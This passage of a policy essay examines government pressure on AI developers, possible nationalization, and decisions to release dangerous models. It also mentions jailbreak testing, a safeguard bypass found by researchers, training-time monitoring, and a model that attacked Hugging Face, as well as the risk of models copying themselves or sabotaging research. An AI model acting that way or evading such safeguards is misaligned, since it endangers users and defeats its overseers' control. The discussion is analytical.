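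On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the new wording. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the DPA to get the software anyway. Rozenshtein notes that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren says that Congress did not pass the DPA to help officials "extort American companies".

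Anthropic refused on February 26, and the administration chose to exclude the company. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On March 3, a week after the meeting, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered that Claude be removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

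Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26. Her order, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, found that the Pentagon had probably violated the company's right to a hearing and had ignored a duty to consider milder measures. On August 27 she permanently struck down one of the two designations. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

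The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that the test under that law is whether a company can manipulate its product in a way that denies the military its use, and that good intentions are no defense. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deliberate subversion rather than a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored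 the government.

The courts took nearly seven months to review a decision that Hegseth had made in a week. By then, Anthropic said it had lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A threat that would fail in court can still work if the company cannot afford to wait for a ruling. Anthropic could afford to wait, but Rozenshtein wrote in February that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

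The two courts also disagreed about the motive. Lin saw retaliation against a critic, while the appeals court saw a buyer who thought a contract term was essential. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. If he believed that, he may have thought he was reducing a risk. Hegseth's own judgment probably mattered, since another defense secretary could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor. But the court record does not show that a taste for risk led to his decision.

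### Equity stakes and two controlling shares

In June the debate shifted from what AI companies must sell to who should own them. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, paid with half their stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, have seats on the companies' boards and pay dividends to citizens.

Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials months earlier. Lichtenberg also cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already held stakes in about 20 companies. Some of these were "golden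 shares", which let the holder veto certain decisions even if the shares are worth very little. Trump's remarks were not an order. The government soon showed that it could control a developer without owning it, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders explain why a chief executive would offer the government part of the company. They argue that AI companies expect to get back more than they give up, because a government that owns shares will adopt policies that protect their value. Ownership could then weaken regulation.

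In November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public at a target value of $1.4 trillion, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) described how the government might gain control of the company for far less. If a company has 100 million identical shares worth $2 each, the government could buy all of it for $200 million, but it could also gain control by buying 51 percent for $102 million. Anthropic separates control from wealth much more sharply. A trust will hold one special share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold another with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share gives its holder any claim on the profits.

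Seizing only those two shares would give the government control of Anthropic while everyone else kept their stock. The government would have to pay something, since control is valuable, but perhaps a small fraction of $1.4 trillion. Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and thinks a court might be skeptical of such an unusual method. A president acting alone would also face the 1952 precedent. The idea is still plausible enough to matter, because the high price of a leading AI company would otherwise be one of the main obstacles to seizing it.

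A government might want only the model and not the company, and the law on compensation is less clear for that kind of taking. As another article in Lawfare explains, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents. Model weights are more like trade secrets than patents, and the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as protected property in a 1984 case about pesticide data.

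### The case for public ownership and the case against it

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Sanders argue that the companies may collapse because new models are expensive, lose their value within months and face free competitors. If that happens, they want the government to turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Congress would supervise the work, and the laboratories could share research instead of repeating each other's training runs. Governments can move fast when a company is failing. In September 2008 the United States took nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. But Anthropic, at least, has had plenty of customers. Lichtenberg reported in June that its yearly revenue was approaching $47 billion and that it was about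 to have its first profitable quarter.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the US government to take the AI companies now, without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men and proposes using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take it from them. His legal plan is weak because the DPA no longer includes a power to take property and the Constitution requires compensation, but his argument about accountability does not depend on which law the government uses.

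Some AI executives have also discussed government ownership. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying in March that it might be better if AGI were a government project. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, told other executives that nationalization was coming if they kept boasting about replacing workers.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, answered the Sanders bill by warning that nationalization would merge corporate and government power and could bring Chinese-style surveillance to America. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues on economic grounds that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who own part of the industry will end up choosing which companies and technical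 approaches survive. He objects to small government stakes as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

Thierer's argument is persuasive for ordinary products, where a bad idea fails and a better one replaces it. It is weaker if one developer's mistake could harm everyone, because nobody could learn from that failure. Sacks's objection is harder to answer because it gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful.

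### Ant Group and Chinese AI companies

In China a leader can stop a company much faster. Ant Group, the payments and lending business founded by Jack Ma, had raised at least $34 billion and planned to begin trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It would have been the largest share offering in history. On October 24 Ma gave a speech criticizing financial regulators. They summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month, citing unnamed officials, that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

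Regulators had their own reasons to worry. Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. Another leader might well have tightened the rules too. Stopping the share sale two days before trading began was a more personal choice, although the evidence for Xi's role comes from anonymous sources.

A sudden order led to more than two years of gradual pressure on Ant, but the state never took ownership of the company. Regulators made it reorganize under stricter rules, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control, reducing his share of the votes from more than 50 percent to about 6.

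The Chinese government has mostly relied on gradual pressure with AI developers too. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a major AI developer, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. The government has not publicly taken ownership of a leading AI developer, and it may see little reason to because it already has so much influence.

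### Why governments seize companies

Expropriation, meaning a government's seizure of private property, is a better comparison for these decisions than war. A company cannot fight back with an army, and a leader knows roughly what there is to gain. But the leader risks driving away investors and skilled staff. Researchers have studied expropriation most closely in the oil industry.

In a simple example, an oil company earns 10 a year and pays half of it in tax. A state company would run the wells less efficiently and earn only 4, so a seizure eventually costs the government 1 a year. In the year of the seizure, though, the wells still run properly and the government gets the full 10 instead of 5. A leader who expects to stay in power for another ten years gains 5 now and loses 10 later, and therefore leaves the company alone. If the oil price triples for a year, the immediate gain rises to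 15 and the same leader does better by seizing the company, but a leader who expects to stay for twenty years still does not. The first leader would also hold back if a court or legislature could impose a penalty of 8.

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) develop a much fuller model of a government and a foreign oil company and test it on nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. Both results hold when the researchers compare each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of hostility to foreign companies, cannot explain them.

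A country can have a legislature and still have weak institutions. In *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, Matthew Wilson and Joseph Wright compare dictatorships with and without legislatures. They find that a legislature is associated with a lower risk of expropriation in regimes where other people can restrain the leader, but not under a personalist ruler. This fits the research on war, in which institutions matter only if they can punish somebody. Cause and effect are harder to establish here, because dictators decide whether to have a legislature, and a dictator who already plans to respect property may create one to reassure investors.

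Legislatures can also demand a seizure. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the British-owned oil industry in 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh became prime minister with a mandate to carry it out. Britain organized a boycott, and two years later a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed him. The Sanders bill would likewise take property by a vote rather than by one person's order.

In *Power Grab* (2020), the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi argues that leaders nationalize to stay in power, using data on state oil companies in many countries and the history of Iran under its last shah. A state company gives leaders better information about how much money the industry makes and more revenue, which they can use to reward supporters. They accept foreign retaliation and a less efficient industry later because they fear losing office sooner. Nationalization therefore depends partly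 on how long a leader expects to stay in office, which is the number that changed the answer in the oil example.

None of these studies measures leaders' appetite for risk. High prices raise the gain from a seizure, weak institutions reduce the penalty, and leaders who fear for their survival give less weight to the future. A leader in danger of losing office may seize an industry for the same reason that Goemans's threatened rulers start wars: they have little to gain from caution.

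The findings about oil carry over to AI only in part. If governments are more likely to seize assets that are worth more, pressure to take over AI companies should rise with their value. Consistent with this, Sanders and Trump made their proposals in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic filed draft papers for share sales. But oil stays in the ground when the engineers leave, whereas a frontier model goes out of date within months, and much of the knowledge needed to build its successor is held by employees who can resign. The essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* raises this problem. Seizing a developer is therefore a poor way to get rich, and a government that did it would more likely want military power or want to stop something dangerous.

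### When control comes by degrees

A sudden seizure of an AI developer does well on most of the five tests. Someone has to sign the order, and the threshold is clear. Authority is concentrated within China's government but much less so within the US government, where Congress would normally have to agree. Leaders are also well insulated from the losses, because shareholders lose the company and taxpayers pay the compensation. The danger is easier to overlook than in a war, because officials can see the seizure as a safety measure.

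A government takeover of an AI developer would be harder to reverse than Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman could return the mills unchanged on the day he lost in court. If a government held an AI developer for two months, it could copy the weights, and some of the best engineers might leave for good. A court could restore the owners' shares, but that would not bring back the engineers or undo the copying.

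Taking control gradually meets the threshold test much less well. If a government bought an ordinary company's shares 6 percent at a time, the ninth purchase would give it a majority, but the official who approved that purchase would see no difference between it and the eighth. Contracts, security clearances, board seats and vetoes can add up to control in the same way. Such a series isn't a single choice, and a leader's character affects it mainly through appointments and priorities.

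Some companies cannot be taken over gradually in this way. Under the structure Porcaro describes, someone who bought all of Anthropic's ordinary shares would still have less than half the votes. The Sanders bill would take half the stock but give the public fund only about a quarter of the votes, unless Congress also changed the company's voting rules. A government that wanted formal control would have to take the special shares directly. The founders' protection against a gradual takeover therefore makes a takeover more like a single decision.

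Gradual pressure can also include one decisive step. The Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic through ordinary contracts until Hegseth set a deadline, which gave Amodei a yes-or-no choice. Hegseth then had to decide whether to carry out his threat. Backing down would have weakened his position with every other supplier. In that situation, a leader's concern for reputation can matter as much as willingness to take risks.

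### Would seizure make AI safer?

Taking over all the leading developers would, like a single state project, relieve the commercial pressure to release models too soon. Taking over only one would leave the others competing and might push investors and engineers toward them.

The Anthropic dispute suggests another danger, which is that a seizure would remove the company's veto over military uses. The company wanted to forbid two uses of its model and the government wanted to allow them. Suppose a company and a government would each independently refuse some dangerous military use 30 percent of the time. If both have to agree, the use goes ahead 49 percent of the time. After a seizure, when only the government decides, that rises to 70 percent. The company's veto matters much less if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere, which is roughly what happened in 2026. It would matter most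 if one developer had a clear lead, but that is also when a government would have the strongest reason to seize that developer.

Whether a government takeover of an AI company would reduce or increase the danger probably depends on whether the government is more cautious than the company. Even if a cautious government took over, its legal power and its copy of the model weights would pass to the next president or party leader, who might be less cautious. In a personalist regime, safety would depend on one person's judgment for as long as that person stayed in power.

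## Releasing a system known to be dangerous

Unless a government takes over, an AI developer mostly decides for itself who may use its models and when. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced a new model and warned that, without safeguards, people could misuse it "to cause serious damage". The company released the model anyway because it trusted the filters it had built. Most releases of dangerous AI will probably look like this. Executives will usually have a model they know is dangerous, safeguards they have tested for a few weeks, and competitors who may soon offer something similar. They will rarely choose to sell something they expect to end in disaster.

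### Where someone can say no

A developer can stop a model at several points before release. During training, the main danger is that the model might harm the computers it runs on or anything it can reach from them. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its controls describes training runs with no live internet connection. Monitoring software stops a job if the model gets online anyway, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

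Employees then start using the model in their own work. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The developer may next give limited access to a few vetted outsiders. General release follows, usually on machines the developer controls. Some developers also publish the weights.

At OpenAI, company leaders approve or reject what the Safety Advisory Group recommends. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of a few board members, can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns, as Jay Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with Californian and European law, covers external deployment. It covers internal deployment, in which staff use the model, only in some cases, to deal with the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

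At Anthropic, specialists write up what a new model can do, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Someone must then decide what to do about that risk, and the October 2024 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left deployment decisions to the chief executive and this officer together.

Both companies wrote these rules and can rewrite them, so an executive can change an inconvenient rule more easily than a president can change an inconvenient law. Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said in August that its framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

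### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In early 2026, Anthropic saw signs during training that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. They were satisfied, and staff started using it on February 24.

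In later tests, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. In April, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners, who would use it to find and fix such flaws in important software.

No rule forced Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic states in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, that its own policy did not require the restriction and that it considered catastrophic risk low. Executives who cared more about revenue could have sold the model to everyone without breaking that policy. The leaders' character may therefore have mattered, but Anthropic writes only that "we decided", so it is hard to tell how much depended on Amodei or anyone else. The evidence of danger was also unusually concrete. Zvi Mowshowitz's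 *Claude Mythos* compares the decision with OpenAI's delayed release in 2019 of GPT-2, a language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI delayed that release because of a vague worry about what people might do with machine-written text.

The restriction was easy to reverse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months, Anthropic went from finding no safeguards good enough to selling a model of the same class to the public. On June 9 it released one new model in two versions with identical weights. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking or most kinds of biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic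 expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

The company had evidence that the classifiers worked. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in brief testing, and Anthropic said preventing such tricks completely was probably impossible. It also said that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and had accepted filters that blocked many harmless requests to do so.

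The biological risk was harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions describes an exercise in which biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Anthropic concluded that the model did not quite reach its threshold for helping people develop new biological weapons, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". It also thought a determined state would have a significant chance of stealing the weights, which would make the classifiers irrelevant.

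Anthropic recognized the danger and published a long description of it. Whether the release was a gamble depends on how good the safeguards were, and people equally willing to take risks could disagree about that.

### The Commerce Department's order

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

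The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company believed the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws.

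According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the same code. This account comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, but the Commerce Department's testing center also examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

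The legal basis was also new. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order or say why it had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which is possible. But officials were apparently worried about more than one company, because two weeks later OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

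The officials may have faced different penalties than the company did. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that leaving a model available leads to an attack that does 100 in damage, and that withdrawing it does 5 in harm to its users and developer. The expected damage from the attack is only 2, so withdrawal does more harm than good. But an official who expects to feel half of the blame for an attack and a tenth of the harm from withdrawal compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 0.5, and orders the withdrawal. A leader who is shielded from the consequences of only one kind of mistake can be too cautious, like this official, or not cautious enough, like a developer that profits from a release and bears little of the damage.

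The order took effect at once, and the government lifted it in stages. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or promises had persuaded officials. The choice that had been exceptional in April was becoming routine, and in September Anthropic released the next versions in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners.

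### Models that nobody can take back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on machines that the company or its business partners controlled. It could not take back information Fable had already given users. But it keeps records of conversations with its most powerful models for 30 days, so it could at least look for signs of misuse.

Moonshot gave up that kind of control over its model Kimi K2 when it published the weights in July 2025. Anyone can copy them, remove the model's safeguards and train it further on hacking. No later order from Moonshot or any government can change the copies people already have. Kimi K2 was far less capable than Fable, but publishing a stronger model's weights would be just as irreversible.

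A developer that plans to publish a model can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This safeguard should last longer than a filter, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than switching a filter off. But it may not remove the danger, since a model that can find and fix flaws in its user's software has much of the ability required to attack someone else's.

Suppose a release is worth 20 to a developer, and there is a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw that would do harm worth 10 a day. If the developer can withdraw the model after three days, the expected harm is 3, and the developer would release it even if it bore all of that harm. If the weights are public, the harm might last 200 days, until defenders have adapted, and the expected harm is 200. The developer would then refuse if it bore all of the harm, but publish if it bore less than a tenth. In this example,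 insulation from the harm changes the decision only when the developer can't withdraw the model.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model, defenders can run it on private systems, and no company or government can cut off its users overnight, as happened to Fable's users. These benefits make publication a reasonable choice for most models. But it takes only one willing developer to make a dangerous model public, which is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

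### Three kinds of evidence about people who could see the danger

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a far larger danger than anyone releasing Fable. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and set fire to the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who led part of the project. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled deciding that the bombs must never be made unless calculations showed that this could not happen. He thought it would be better to lose to the Nazis than to risk the end of humanity.

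Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's reasoning. Physicists at Los Alamos later calculated that burning nitrogen would always release less energy than the hot gas would lose as radiation, so a fire would go out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

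The scientists at Los Alamos went ahead because they believed that the chance of disaster was practically zero, not because they were unusually willing to risk the world. Nobody was insulated from that disaster, so only their beliefs could make the difference. Their method could still have failed, and they could not have learned from the mistake afterwards. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points to a similar mistake in an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, when scientists from the same laboratory wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

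Vladimir Putin's decision to promote a Covid-19 vaccine is closer to a product release. On August 11, 2020, he announced that Russia had become the first country to register a vaccine against the disease, Sputnik V, and said that one of his daughters had taken it. The developers had tested it on only 76 people, enough to see whether it produced an immune response but too few to show whether it prevented illness or had rare side effects. A Russian association of companies that run clinical trials had asked the health minister to wait for a large trial.

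Putin was seeking prestige and could expect to keep his job if the vaccine disappointed, so the case fits the idea that insulated leaders accept more risk. In the United States, Donald Trump also wanted a vaccine quickly, but in October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration insisted on about two months of safety data from large trials. The Russian gamble was smaller than it looked, because the registration was conditional, a trial with more than 20,000 people followed, and mass vaccination started only in December. Interim results in The Lancet in February 2021 put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6 percent, although other scientists questioned some of the data. The good result does not show that the decision was wise, because nobody could have known in August how well the vaccine would work.

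These are two famous cases, and an unchecked leader's choices can turn out well or badly. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira predicted roughly this for companies in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). People who have to agree on a decision tend to reject one another's most extreme ideas, whereas a company whose chief executive decides alone gets that person's best and worst ideas. Powerful chief executives should therefore produce more variable results, even if their average results are no different.

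They tested this on 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the company, held other top titles such as chair of the board, or was the only executive on the board. Companies with powerful chief executives did have more variable stock returns, and appeared more often among both the best and the worst performers.

The finding supports the idea that individual judgment matters more when nobody can overrule it. It doesn't show that powerful executives like risk, since a confident person with unusual opinions would produce the same pattern. The unpredictability could also come first, if companies in unpredictable industries give their leaders more freedom. Amodei and Altman both co-founded their companies, so they are powerful by at least one of the study's measures. Variable results from ordinary products are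 a problem mainly for shareholders, but they are worse for a dangerous AI system, because one very bad result could harm people everywhere and good results elsewhere would not make up for it.

### What a race does to a cautious developer

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that it found it alarming that the world was moving quickly toward superhuman AI without stronger safety measures across the industry, but it kept building AI. A company can do both if it thinks that stopping would only let someone else get there first. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety developers would maintain in such a race.

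Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

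Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and one has a lead of *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back only if

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level can rise to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. A longer lead has the same effect. This fits the case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could hold back at modest cost partly because nobody else was selling anything quite like it.

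Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the enmity is 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5. If everyone knows every team's capability, the average falls to about 0.33, because close rivals know that they are close and reduce their safety. More teams also make the race more dangerous in this example. With five teams, the safety level is 0.2 without the information and averages about 0.17 with it.

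The teams maximize their expected payoffs, so none of them is bold or cautious. Caution can be added by having the team that is behind count a disaster as −1 instead of 0. Overtaking then becomes less attractive, and the highest level of safety the leader can choose without being overtaken doubles to 2*d*/*e*. With the same lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70 percent to 40. If only the leading team becomes more cautious, the chance stays at 70 percent, because the leader still has to stay ahead of a rival that would take the risk.

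Therefore, the people running the second-best developer may matter more than those running the best one, and a leader who wrongly believes a rival is reckless will cut safety needlessly.

The model exaggerates how desperate the situation is. It has a single winner and a single finish line, which Arbel and Tokson think AI development lacks. Teams in the model cannot negotiate, accept regulation or share safety methods. The model also leaves out insulation, because it treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. It therefore fits a release that could kill everybody better than one that helps criminals break into a few thousand companies.

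### How closely a release resembles an order to attack

The answer depends on what the developer is releasing and to whom.

| Test | Staff use | General release on the developer's machines | Publication of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated authority | High: managers decide, with little outside involvement | Fairly high, but a board can delay it and a government may stop it | High until publication, and none afterward |
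| A threshold | Weak: access spreads from team to team | Clear, though limited access can blur it | Very clear |
| Recognized danger | Often low, because staff find problems by using the model | High if the developer has tested it thoroughly | High for known abilities, lower for what others may add |
| Insulation | Moderate: the company itself may be the first victim | Moderate: lawsuits, lost customers and official orders | Often high, because harm is hard to trace to the developer |
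| Difficulty of reversal | Low, unless the model has already done damage | Low for access, high for harm already done | Very high |

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is the closest parallel to starting a war, because someone has to approve it on a particular day and nobody can reverse it afterward. A general release with good monitoring is more like sending troops to a border, because the developer can still withdraw the model, as a leader can order the troops back.

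Some executives are much better protected from removal than others. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid, but reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board might have more support after a disaster, which this dispute did not involve. Still, the episode suggests that a board's power to remove a chief executive means little if employees and investors side with the executive against the board.

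A leader's appetite for risk probably matters most in deciding how much testing is enough. Anthropic could have chosen five hundred or ten thousand hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards instead of a thousand. Nobody can calculate the right number, and each extra week costs money and gives rivals time.

### Does the decision come too late to matter?

By the time executives discuss a release, staff have often been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's employees had at least five weeks with Mythos Preview before any outside partner received it, and the company also describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5. A dangerous model could copy itself, sabotage research or break into another company's computers during this period. OpenAI had not yet released the model that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

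OpenAI had similar trouble with a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few staff used the model and saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and designed better tests. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing, and gave this as a reason for pausing training after the Hugging Face attack.

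The formal decision can also come late, after everyone has prepared for a release. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic had set prices, given customers early access and doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A chief executive who refused then would have disappointed most of the company. Allison's argument about the Cuban missile crisis also applies here, with engineers and sales staff in place of the Air Force.

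Some releases hardly involve a decision at all. Nobody treated OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a momentous choice, though it became one of the most important releases in the history of AI. OpenAI had already offered similar models to programmers, and few people there expected a simple chat page to attract much attention. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later said that the board had not heard about the launch in advance and learned of it on Twitter.

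The objection is strongest for dangers that come from the model's own behavior. For those, the decisions to continue training or give staff access matter more than the decision to launch, and are easier to overlook. Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before continuing training runs are attempts to add an earlier decision, when someone can still refuse without losing much.

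When the danger is misuse by outsiders, release is still the decision that matters most. Criminals and hostile governments could do far more harm with Mythos Preview than a few thousand employees could. Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for weeks when the company decided, against its commercial interest, not to sell it to everyone. Its leaders still had a real choice in April, and people with different priorities could have chosen differently.

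## Attacking a rival's data centers

A leader who orders a missile strike on another country's data centers is using military force, so research on war applies more directly to this decision than to the other three. Most studies of who starts conflicts would count the strike as a militarized dispute, even if a private company owned the data centers, because the buildings are on another state's territory.

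Those studies would miss much of what a government might do to a rival's AI program, because the standard list includes only acts that are overt, deliberate and authorized by a government. Agents who bribe an engineer, cut a fiber-optic cable or corrupt a training run try to hide what they are doing. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted it.

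Secret attacks may well be more common than open ones. In the replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig 2024), which cover preventive attacks on nuclear programs from 1942 to 2023, attackers used assassination most often, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. The finding that personalist leaders start more disputes therefore covers only part of the decision to attack a data center, and a government that prefers sabotage can look peaceful in data on disputes.

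The data include open threats of military force. This matters because the best-known proposal for attacking data centers relies mainly on threats.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

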